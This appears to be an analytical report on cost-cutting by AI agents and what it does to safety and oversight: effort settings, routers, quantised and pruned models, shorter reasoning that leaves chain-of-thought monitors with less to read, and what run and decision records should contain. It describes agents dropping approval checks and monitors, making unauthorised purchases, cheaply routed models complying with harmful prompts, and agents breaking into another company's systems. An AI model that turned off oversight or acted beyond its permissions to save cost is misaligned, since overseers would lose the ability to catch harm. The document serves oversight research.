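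Anthropic described an automatic tuning tool for Claude models in a blog post of 8 September 2026. According to @IT's *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果 Claudeのトークンを浪費する6つのアンチパターン*, a Japanese report on the post, the tool sets aside some tasks for a final test. It then proposes changes to the configuration, reads the failures on the remaining tasks and tries to fix them. In a customer-support benchmark, the final configuration got 98.9% right on the tickets used for tuning but 90.5% on 14 tickets that were not. Selecting a configuration for its results on the tuning tickets would produce a gap like this, but the new tickets may also have been harder, and 14 is too few to tell. An operator who saw only the tuning score would have expected far fewer errors than occurred on the new tickets.

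### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, to save time or tokens, and all three made it worse. People decided on these changes, so this is not a case of an agent adapting by itself. Anthropic explained what had happened in a postmortem on 23 April, after about six weeks of complaints. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

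| Change | Dates in force | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Delays so long that the program seemed frozen |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April, when Anthropic fixed a fault in it | Faster and cheaper resumption |
| A limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies | 16 to 20 April | Wordy answers from the new model, Opus 4.7 |

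In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but was much faster for most tasks. It also used less of each user's allowance. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, called it a sweet spot "for most users". Even if he was right, a setting that suits most tasks can still fail on the hard ones, like the small model that suits most customers. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind them that they could switch back to high effort, but most stayed on medium. The company eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

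The deletion of old reasoning went wrong because of a programming error. To save money, Anthropic stores the processed text of a conversation in a cache, so that it doesn't have to process it all again for each new message. The cache expires when a session has been idle for a while, and the next message then requires processing the whole text again. Anthropic planned to shorten the text at that point by deleting old reasoning once. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

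The same error also raised the cost of using Claude Code. A cache only works if the start of the conversation is unchanged, so each deletion forced the system to process text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. In principle, engineers could have found the fault by investigating this faster use, before anyone had measured the damage to code quality.

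The symptom was hard to interpret because it had other causes. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026) dates the first complaints to 23 March, three days before the faulty change. One subscriber's usage had jumped from 21% to 100% of the limit on a single prompt. Anthropic told users that it had tightened limits at peak hours and that about 7% of them would reach limits they would not have reached before. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps* reports a similar explanation from Lydia Hallie of Anthropic, who also pointed to very long conversations. These causes were probably real, and the faulty change can't explain complaints that came before it. But when a harmless cause explains part of a rise in cost, it can be easier to overlook a fault that explains the rest. Comparing the cost per turn in sessions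 that had been idle with that in other sessions might have separated the two, because the fault affected only the idle ones.

Anthropic tested the word limit for several weeks and found no decline in its usual evaluations. It ran a broader set only when it was investigating the complaints, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points, a test with 200 tasks could not reliably detect the drop, because the difference between two scores of around 93% has a standard error of more than 2.5 points.

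The internal tests missed the other problems for different reasons. Many employees weren't using the public version of Claude Code. The deletion fault affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. It also got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked inconsistent, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's figures held up partly because they came from situations where the faults were rare or absent.

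One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, had more revealing records. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that her team's checks for behaviour such as giving up early found no violations in early March but later found about 10 a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning. Anthropic disputed this part of her explanation, and Cherny said the update changed only what users could see. Her records are better evidence that Claude's behaviour changed than of what caused the change.

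Claude was also making some decisions about its own resource use during this period. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had by default set its own reasoning length, though Anthropic does not list this among the causes of the decline. InfoQ also cites Reddit users who found that Claude Code was passing tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. One of them pointed out that a person working with the agent would notice poor results, but an automated process might run several more tasks before anyone did. This evidence is anecdotal, and the postmortem doesn't discuss it.

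Some users suspected that Anthropic's real aim was to save computing power. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*), but it denies ever degrading its models on purpose. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the aim was to shorten delays or save computing power, because less reasoning does both, and the result for users was the same in either case.

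### When cost and quality improve together

In the blog post about its tuning tool, Anthropic argued that many applications can become cheaper and more accurate at the same time, using the customer-support benchmark as its main example. @IT reports that the tool started with Opus 4.8 at high effort and ended with a smaller model, Sonnet 5, at low effort. The new configuration got 90.5% right on the 14 new tickets, compared with 78.6% for the original, and cost about a fifth as much. The tuning score exaggerated how good the new configuration was, but it still seems to have been an improvement, although 14 tickets is a small sample.

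When the tool first switched to Sonnet 5, a smaller model, the cost fell to one cent per ticket, but accuracy on the tuning tickets dropped from 98.9% to 88.9%. The tool then improved the prompt, partly by adding routing rules, which brought accuracy back to 98.9% at the same cost.

Another tool that Anthropic tested removes outdated instructions from prompts. On average it cut costs by 14.6% and raised accuracy by 5.3%. These results probably overstate the tool's benefits, because Anthropic had put a known type of bad instruction into each test prompt for it to find. They still illustrate the most favourable case for cutting costs, in which the instructions removed were making the answers worse.

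More often, the extra work is unnecessary. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran a mid-range model three times at each of three effort levels on a coding task and a set of mathematical problems. Every run got full marks, but high effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the code and about a third longer on the problems. Saxton concludes that more reasoning helps only if the task needs more reasoning than it is getting. He acknowledges that 18 runs on two small tasks don't show whether this holds for long, hard work.

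Extra effort can improve accuracy much more on some hard tasks than on others. On the 50 most difficult tasks in a coding benchmark called FrontierCode, Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 30.9% at maximum effort, 19.4 percentage points more than at low effort, for about 3.5 times the cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the newer Fable 5.1 cost 46% more at maximum effort than at the next level down and scored only half a point higher, which could be chance. An agent that learned from the exam to avoid maximum effort would do badly if it did the same on the coding tasks.

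Anthropic's effort setting governs how many files Claude reads, how many checks it runs and how many steps it completes before it replies, according to a Taiwanese news report, *不是最大模型就最好！Claude官方公開省Token秘訣 Fable、Sonnet最佳分工曝光* (吳, 2026). The company recommends raising the setting when Claude has read too little or skipped its tests. Lowering it should therefore be safe only if the task doesn't depend on that reading and checking. For the support agent, low effort is probably safe for questions about opening hours but not for reports of fraud.

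It also helps if the proxy has a direct effect on the goal. In August 2026, Anthropic's engineers used Claude to speed up the claude.ai website and desktop app. Loading times varied too much to serve as a test, so Claude used a proxy, the number of processor instructions the software ran. Running fewer instructions usually makes software faster. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that in one frequently used part of the program, 48% fewer instructions cut elapsed time by 78%. By Anthropic's own account, none of the 3,000 or so changes caused a problem for customers. Engineers approved every change and tried the riskiest ones on employees first. Software of this kind is also easier to check than advice, since a faster page should look the same as before.

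Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify more general conditions under which an incomplete objective is safe to optimise. If the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and the objective values the remaining attributes correctly, any improvement in the objective also improves the person's utility. This is difficult to apply because someone has to know which attributes were omitted, or find a way to protect them without knowing.

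They also consider a person who keeps revising the objective. The person includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and the machine may reduce other attributes only to improve these. Utility is then certain to rise if the changes are small enough. The machine must therefore work slowly enough for the person to update the objective before it goes too far. If the machine may also waste resources, revising the objective offers no protection in the worst case, and the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately.

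The support agent's savings show why the timing matters. Moving the routine requests to the small model saves $9 for each additional wrong answer. Moving the critical requests as well saves only about 26 cents for each additional wrong answer, and those wrong answers do real harm. A manager who reviewed the results after the routine requests had moved could decide not to move the critical ones. If the agent moved all the requests in one night, the manager would see only that the bill had fallen to $100 and that accuracy was still above the floor.

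## Safety properties that accuracy scores leave out

An agent that cuts its costs may also become less safe, even if its accuracy score stays above the floor. For example, the support agent should refuse to give anyone another customer's home address. If the company built its evaluation set from ordinary questions with known answers, the set contains no requests like this, so the agent could stop refusing them without any change in its score.

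Measured accuracy, $\hat{A}(\theta)$, depends only on whether the final outputs match the known answers in the evaluation set. A safety property is a requirement on the system's behaviour. It may apply to requests that the evaluation set doesn't contain, or to parts of a run other than the final answer. If $D_j$ stands for the situations in which property $j$ matters, the system's record on that property is

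$$S_j(\theta) = P_{x \sim D_j}(\text{the run on } x \text{ meets requirement } j).$$

Two configurations can have the same $\hat{A}$ and very different values of $S_j$, so an accuracy floor doesn't limit how far $S_j$ can fall. A larger sample of ordinary requests would eventually show that the small model handles fraud reports badly, but it would never show that the agent gives out addresses, because nobody in the sample asks for one.

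Four safety properties are especially exposed to cost-cutting, because each is cheaper to drop than to keep.

| Property | Cost of keeping it | Why an accuracy score can miss its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | A model good enough to recognise them; some customers turned away by mistake | The test contains no harmful requests |
| Resisting manipulation, such as instructions that an outsider plants in a web page | A stronger model or extra screening | Nobody attacks the test |
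| Readable reasoning | Tokens and time | The test covers only the answer |
| Checking steps, such as asking for approval before a payment | Tokens, time and interruptions | Most runs end the same way without them |

A more accurate model isn't always a safer one. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. It counted "misaligned outcomes", such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. The table compares these with the models' scores on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of AI.

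| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical score | 55.7 | 57.7 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Misaligned outcomes | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra did best on both measures. Sol beat Terra on the medical test but caused more misaligned outcomes. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison shows only that a ranking on one may not hold on the other. Resistance to manipulation also varies between models. In tests with the security company Gray Swan, attackers who planted malicious instructions and had 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

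### Which model receives the harmful requests

A router built to save money also determines which model receives harmful requests. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The routers had learned from human and AI judgments of which of two models gave the better answer. The table shows how often each router chose GPT-4o for 50 harmful prompts and for 50 one-step arithmetic problems.

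| Router | Harmful prompts sent to GPT-4o | Arithmetic sent to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 98% |
| Language model | 48% | 100% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

Mistral complied with every harmful prompt, whereas GPT-4o refused them all when they were plainly worded. A company using only GPT-4o would therefore have produced no harmful answers to these prompts, but with the matrix-factorisation router, which Kassem and colleagues considered the best of the three, it would have produced 48. With that router, the company would also have paid GPT-4o's price for sums that Mistral could do equally well.

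These routers estimate whether the stronger model's answer would win a comparison. Refusals may not win many comparisons, which could explain why the routers estimated little benefit from sending harmful prompts to GPT-4o. That explanation is a guess, but the training data probably played a part, since 45 of the 48 prompts that went to Mistral closely resembled examples in it.

Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. A newer small model might refuse far more often, so the 48 harmful answers are not an estimate for a system built today. One of Amazon's commercial routers sent 10% of the harmful prompts to the stronger of two Claude models, while another sent 69.3% to the stronger of two Llama models. Kassem and colleagues don't report how often the weaker Claude and Llama models complied, so these percentages alone don't show which router was safer.

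People who send requests can also influence the choices of some routers.

### Smaller and compressed models

Companies can also save money by compressing a model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation) or removing parts of the network (pruning). The quickest way to decide whether the compressed version is good enough is to compare its answers with the original's.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests. He compared 45 quantised versions of six small models with the least compressed version of each. He called a version a "hidden danger" if the quality of its ordinary answers fell by no more than two percentage points while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten. Nine of the 45 met this definition. The worst was a version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality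 score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68. A company that tested safety only when quality looked doubtful would probably have approved it.

The compression method mattered a great deal. Seven of the nine hidden dangers were among 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. None were among the 22 versions in the milder GGUF formats, whose refusal rates changed by less than three points. This fits earlier work by Hong and colleagues, cited in *Silent Alarm* (2026), which found that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. Compression can also make a model refuse more often.

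Kadadekar also tested four measurements of the models' internals as a quick way to identify the dangerous versions, but none reliably separated them from the others. Dangerous versions tended to lose their standard opening phrases for refusals, and a simpler score based on such changes flagged all nine, plus one borderline case. He developed and tested the score on the same versions, so it might do worse on others.

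Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely a model's text resembled reference answers, which is not the same as accuracy. The largest models he tested had about seven billion parameters, and AI judges classified which answers were refusals. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of the answers it checked, and its ratings did not overturn any of the hidden dangers he had identified.

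There is also evidence that behaviour can change while accuracy holds steady. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Dutta and colleagues found that quantisation switched 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, even when overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. At 5%, about 500 of the support agent's 10,000 daily answers would switch. The company's accuracy score would barely change, because newly correct answers would offset most of the newly wrong ones.

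Pruning usually damages a model enough that it needs some retraining, and a company has to choose the text for it. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that the unpruned models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the model family, and the pruned ones between 29% and 51%. One planning method allotted none of a Qwen model's retraining text to safety. The resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% for the original. It also refused only 6% of harmless prompts, compared with 51%, so customers might well have preferred it. Retraining that included safety examples brought back the refusals of both unsafe and harmless prompts.

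Some methods prune a model differently for each request, so the model adapts as it runs. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), an existing method of this kind removed 30% of Llama 2 7B, and the pruned model accepted 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused. A version that protected the parts of the model most involved in refusing reduced this to 21.6%.

Pruning can improve safety when that is the aim. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a model without safety training that gave unsafe answers 22.8% of the time. Removing selected parts of the model cut that rate to under 2% but also lowered its usefulness score from 8.07 to about 7. The danger in compression therefore comes largely from choosing a compressed model without measuring its safety.

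### Shorter reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read

A second model can read an agent's reasoning and look for misconduct. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two properties such a monitor needs. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Cutting costs threatens coverage in particular, since a short note can be clear and still leave out why the agent approved a refund.

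*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that penalising a model for long reasoning might make it skip important steps. An agent that minimises its token bill faces a similar penalty.

OpenAI has since tested how well a monitor works when models reason for longer or shorter periods, using tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). In some tests, the testers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. In others, it has to work out which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or all of these.

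OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which is the share of runs with misconduct that it flags multiplied by the share of runs without misconduct that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that gets 90% of each group right scores 0.81. A monitor that flags every run catches all the misconduct but scores zero, because it leaves no run unflagged.

Monitors generally did better when models reasoned for longer, as Guan and colleagues had also found. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often left out or weakened the evidence they needed. At the medium effort setting, Astra reasoned much less than Sol, so an operator who switched from Sol to Astra without changing the effort setting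 could lose some of this evidence.

At greater lengths, the gap between the models mostly closed, but it remained in two tests. In one of them, the testers' change influenced Astra's answers, but the reason Astra gave seemed independent of that change. More tokens would not fix this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the monitor in all these tests, and it may interpret its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's.

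OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing partly that it behaves better than Sol. In simulated coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI identified that behaviour by judging the model's reasoning, so a model that wrote less reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving better. Shorter reasoning probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in the workplace tests, which counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases.

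Suppose the support agent finds it can handle refund disputes with 200 reasoning tokens instead of 2,000 and get the same score. If an investigator later asks why it refunded one customer three times, the reasoning may contain no explanation. Checking the agent's final decisions would not fully make up for the missing reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that a monitor that checks only conclusions will pass a faulty argument if its conclusion looks acceptable.

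The loss matters less when the action shows the problem, such as a payment to a stranger's account. Monitors that saw only actions and final output did better with Astra than with Sol. Long reasoning also doesn't help operators who can't read it, including most customers of commercial models. They depend on the provider for any monitoring of the full reasoning.

### Why oversight is easy to cut

Suppose the support company pays for a check, and let $c$ be its daily cost. If $m$ is 1 when the check runs and 0 when it doesn't, the daily bill becomes

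$$C(\theta) + c\,m.$$

A check that looks only for misconduct doesn't improve $\hat{A}$ and usually adds some latency. An agent told to find the cheapest configuration that meets the accuracy floor and the time limit will therefore always choose $m = 0$. This is true however small $c$ is and however much harm the check prevents, because the objective doesn't include that harm.

For example, a second model might read the support agent's reasoning before any large refund goes out. This check costs $20 a day and stops one fraudulent $5,000 refund every 100 days on average, which saves $50 a day. The agent's figures include only the $20 cost.

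Adding fraud losses to the objective might not stop the agent from turning off the check either. If the agent turns it off for a 30-day trial, and each day has an independent 1% chance of a fraudulent refund, there is a 74% chance that none occurs. The trial would then show a saving of $600 and no harm. Even if a fraud did occur, it might go undetected without the check, so the number of recorded frauds could fall because nobody was looking for them.

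Some checks are less likely to be dropped. If agents get more tasks right when they verify their work, as the transcripts studied by Kapoor and colleagues suggest, the accuracy floor gives them some reason to keep verifying.

By default, OpenAI instructs its models to ask the user before consequential actions, such as making a purchase. The user has to stop and reply, so an agent trying to reduce delays would have a reason to skip this check. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of relevant cases without the instruction and 7.4% with it.

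Whether a check is worth the resources it uses can depend on the rest of the agent's configuration. Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes was only slightly higher without the instruction to ask for approval (3.4%) than with it (3.0%), so an agent running on Astra might reasonably conclude that asking was a waste of time. If it later switched to Sol to save money and still didn't ask, its rate would be 18.8%, compared with 8.0% for Sol with the instruction.

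AI developers face the same pressure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that each developer may hesitate to pay for readable reasoning unless it knows its competitors will too. Models that reason without writing anything down could be more efficient, which gives developers another reason to give up readable reasoning.

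A monitor's benefit is easiest to see after an incident it could have prevented. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its monitor of the agents' reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. This claim comes from the company responsible, and the monitor may have been off for reasons unrelated to cost.

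Developers can also measure the benefit without waiting for an incident, by setting up tests in which some runs contain misconduct and comparing a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that sees only actions. Davies and Bearman call the difference "uplift" and want every leading developer to report it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish such comparisons, but their methods differ too much for the results to be compared directly. A company could similarly plant simulated fraudulent refunds, count how many its check stops, and weigh that figure against the $20.

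### Whether routing can make a system safer

Routing can threaten safety, but a company can also use it to protect users. ChatGPT's router, for instance, sent messages from people in distress to models that OpenAI thought would handle them better. Different models fail on different requests, so a router that sent every request to the model that would answer it most safely could do better than any single model.

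Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, calculated how much a perfect router could reduce harmful answers. They used published answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests, with AI judges deciding which answers were harmful. In groups of five models, the best single model gave harmful answers to 10.6% of requests on average. A perfect router would have reduced this to 2.9%.

A real router has only the request to go on when it predicts which model will be safe. Researchers can test whether it helps by comparing it with sending every request to one model, but the result depends on how they choose that model. They often choose the one that did best on the test requests. This is unfair to the router, because nobody can know which model will do best before seeing the results. Luck inflates that model's score in the same way that it makes the best of 50 equally good configurations look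 better than it is.

For a fair comparison, Bhatti and Vaddina used the same set of requests to choose the fixed model and train the router. The requests fell into seven categories, and both were tested on categories absent from training, since a safety router has to deal with unfamiliar dangers. The table gives the average share of harmful answers.

| | Groups of two models | Groups of five models |
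|---|---|---|
| Fixed model chosen with hindsight | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Fixed model chosen in advance | 23.0% | 16.2% |
| Router | 22.3% | 13.9% |

The router performed worse than the model chosen with hindsight but, on average, slightly better than the model chosen in advance. The median difference from the model chosen in advance was zero, because in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on group size, the router sent every test request to that same model. Almost all of the router's average advantage came from occasionally picking a better single model for every request, and very little came from matching individual requests to models.

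Routing did much better on familiar categories. When Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, the router beat even the model chosen with hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. It also predicted harmful answers better, with an AUROC of 0.86 on familiar categories compared with 0.65 on new ones. A support company whose fraud reports resemble last month's could therefore benefit from a router, but shouldn't rely on it when a new kind of fraud appears.

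The size of the advantage from hindsight is less certain. Most of the extra advantage on new categories came from a single category, copyright. Across all 44 models, the extra advantage was about 11 points when two judges' verdicts were combined, but only about one point under one of the judges alone. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the analysis on other collections of safety tests, and only three of seven collections met the standard they had set in advance for showing that new categories increase the advantage.

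Bhatti and Vaddina also examined AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools while some of the data they retrieve contains malicious instructions. Even a perfect router that chose a model before each run would have reduced harmful outcomes by at most two percentage points. This is partly because such a router has only the user's request as input, and the malicious instructions arrive later. The benchmark has also become too easy. Its safest configuration caused harm in only 0.2% of scenarios, which leaves a router almost nothing to improve. Bhatti and Vaddina acknowledge that AgentDojo can't show what routing would achieve among models with different weaknesses.

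Adding a defence to a model made a bigger difference than routing. On AgentDojo, the best defence reduced GPT-4o's harm rate from 47.7% to 6.8%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o had far more room for improvement than the safest models, but this one suggests that a company with an unsafe model should consider adding a defence before building a router.

These comparisons mostly concern harm, but a company has other reasons to route requests between models. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A company that used it for every request would turn away many ordinary customers. A good router could reserve it for sensitive requests. The safest model may also cost too much to use for every request, as the large model might for the support company.

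But a router protects critical requests only if it identifies them as critical. If a new kind of fraud made the support company's router miss half of them, wrong answers to critical requests would rise from 10 to 45 a day, and the daily bill would fall by $9.

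## What to record, and who should do the recording

If the support company's bill falls by $9 because its router starts missing fraud reports, the manager can find the cause only from records. The four abilities that make up legibility determine what those records must contain.

To attribute an answer, the manager needs its configuration, $\theta_t$, stored with it. To reproduce the answer, the manager also needs the customer's message and the results the agent's tools returned at the time. To predict what the agent will do, the manager needs a copy of the policy $\pi_t$ and the history $h_t$. To intervene, the manager needs a copy of the earlier rules to restore and the evidence behind the new ones.

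### Records of runs and records of decisions

A run record describes how the agent handled one request, including the model, tokens, times, tool results and outcome. A decision record describes how the agent chose a configuration, including the options it considered, the estimates it compared, the rule it applied, and the configuration before and after the change.

A cost dashboard adds up run records by day, model or team, so it can show that the large model accounts for $20 of the $118 bill. It can't show an option that the agent rejected, because nobody paid for it. It also can't show a rule for a situation that hasn't arisen yet, such as the $150 threshold for switching to the small model.

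Some companies record what an agent does but not what its work costs. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* describes an audit log from PubMatic, an advertising technology company, for agents that buy advertising. The log stores the time and details of every change an agent makes, and staff at the agency Rise use it to ask why the agent made the change. It doesn't show what the agent's work cost in tokens. Rise's staff estimate that cost from licence fees, token spending, working time and the share of the campaign budget that paid for advertising, a calculation one executive called "a very rough math equation".

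The operator of an adaptive agent needs records of the agent's runs, records of the decisions that set its rules, and a way to link them. If every run record includes the number of the rule set in force, anyone who finds a bad answer can look up the decision that led to it.

### A decision record for the support agent

Suppose that one night in March the support agent writes its rule sending refund disputes to the small model, and that these disputes make up 60 of the 200 critical requests a day. The table shows a complete record of that decision.

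| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Number 212, 3 March, 02:10 | Host software |
| Trigger | Nightly cost review | Host software |
| Scope | Messages classed as refund disputes, about 60 a day | Host software |
| Options considered | Large model, $6.00 a day; small model, $0.60 a day | Agent |
| Estimates used | Large model right on 192 of 200 test tasks; small model right on 191 | Host software |
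| Source of estimates | Evaluation set 14, tasks labelled "refund" | Host software |
| Rule applied | Use the cheapest model that scores within one point of the best | Host software |
| Stated reason | Nearly equal quality on refunds at a tenth of the cost | Agent |
| Configuration before | Rule set 31: large model, version L4, medium effort, prompt 8, standard tools | Host software |
| Configuration after | Rule set 32: small model, version S2, medium effort, prompt 8, standard tools | Host software |
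| Expected effect | $5.40 a day saved; 0.3 more wrong answers a day | Agent |
| Authority | Within the agent's permissions; nobody reviewed it | Host software |
| Way back | Restore rule set 31 | Host software |
| Result after a week | $5.38 a day saved; nobody checked the answers | Host software |

A month later, the small model tells a customer who wants a refund that a fraudulent charge is genuine. The manager traces the run record to rule set 32, and from there to decision 212. The manager then opens evaluation set 14 and finds that all 200 refund tasks are about when a refund will arrive, and none involves a disputed charge.

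The agent's scores and arithmetic were correct, but they applied to a different kind of request. If the small model gets 60% of disputes right, as it does with other critical requests, the rule has added about 21 wrong answers a day to save $5.40. The record also shows that a lasting correction requires adding disputes to the evaluation set as well as restoring the old rules. The dashboard would have shown only a fall in daily cost from $118 to about $113, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

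The manager can check part of this record without trusting the agent, by applying the stated rule to the stored estimates. Here the result is the small model, since it is half a point behind the large one. If the result had been the large model, the record would be incomplete or the agent would have acted on something else. The manager can't test the agent's stated reason this way. If a language model chooses without a fixed rule, the best available test is to give it the same information several times and see how often it makes the same choice.

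This full record is necessary only when the rules change. For each of the agent's 10,000 daily requests, it is enough to store the rule set's number and the rule that matched the message.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

The company can record runs using OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common names and formats for telemetry so that different vendors' tools can read the same data. A span records one operation, such as a model call, and linked spans form a trace of the whole run.

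*Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of fields for generative AI, includes most of what a run record should contain. It has separate fields for the number of tokens read, written, taken from a cache and used for reasoning. It also has fields for the agent's version, request settings, the arguments and results of tool calls, and evaluator scores.

Two of the fields record the names of the model the program requested and the model that responded. If the support agent requests the large model and the provider reports that another one responded, comparing the fields reveals the switch. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends but doesn't require recording the responding model. The comparison also fails when a provider updates a model but keeps its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant.

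The list has no field for the price of a call, the reasoning effort setting, the options a router considered or the reason for its choice. The company can calculate the price from the token counts if it keeps that day's price list. The missing effort setting causes more trouble, because an operator could see that a model had used fewer reasoning tokens but not whether someone had lowered the setting or the requests had become easier. Companies can add their own fields, but other vendors' tools may not be able to interpret them.

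The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI fields in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, the version that added a count of reasoning tokens. Version 1.42 moved the fields into a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found on 21 August that the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. The repository includes spans for an agent's planning steps, which could hold part of a decision record.

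Programs that used version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions are supposed to keep the old field names until someone opts in to the new ones. Two parts of a company's system may therefore store the same measurement under different names, so each record should include the version it follows.

### Who measures

The numbers in a run record come from the agent, the model provider, and the host, which is the software that runs the agent and carries out its calls for the operator.

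| | Can observe directly | Cannot observe | Possible reason to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Options it considered | What the provider ran | The figures decide how well it scores |
| Host | Times, requests, tool results, calls that pass through it | Hidden reasoning; which model the provider ran | The operator may want to report savings |
| Provider | Model, tokens, hidden reasoning | Whether the answer helped the customer | It charges by the token and pays to run the model |

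The agent is the only source for some parts of a decision record, but it shouldn't supply the figures the operator uses to judge it. In the ROME incident, for example, the developers traced the mining to the agent with the help of the firewall's timestamps.

An operator can place the host's recorder inside the agent's framework or at its boundary. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, uses this distinction to classify logging methods. A recorder inside the framework can capture planning steps and state changes, but an agent that can edit its own code may be able to edit that recorder too.

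The usual recorder at the boundary between the agent and the model provider is a gateway, a separate program that relays calls to models. According to Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells one, a gateway can record the requested and responding models, the delay, the tokens and the routing. It misses local tools, the agent's planning and any call that bypasses it. The operator therefore also needs a recorder inside the agent, and should make the gateway the only route to the provider.

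According to Digiday, staff at the advertising agency Dept no longer choose models. They send a prompt or launch an agent, and Dept's gateway directs each request to a model on commercial or legal grounds. Dept made this change after some people used 1.5 million tokens in a day. When the gateway chooses the model, it can also record the options and the rule it applied, so nobody has to ask the agent to explain the choice.

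### Agent Harness Awareness

An agent can also keep the choice while the host does all the measuring. Agrawal and Nagpal (2026), in *Agent Harness Awareness*, propose a design of this kind, named after the harness, another word for the host software. It has four steps:

1. The host measures how each tool has performed recently and which limits apply.
2. A fixed program selects the relevant facts and labels them with their source and age.
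3. The model uses the task and these facts to choose an action.
4. The host checks the current state again, enforces the limits, and carries out the action or refuses it.

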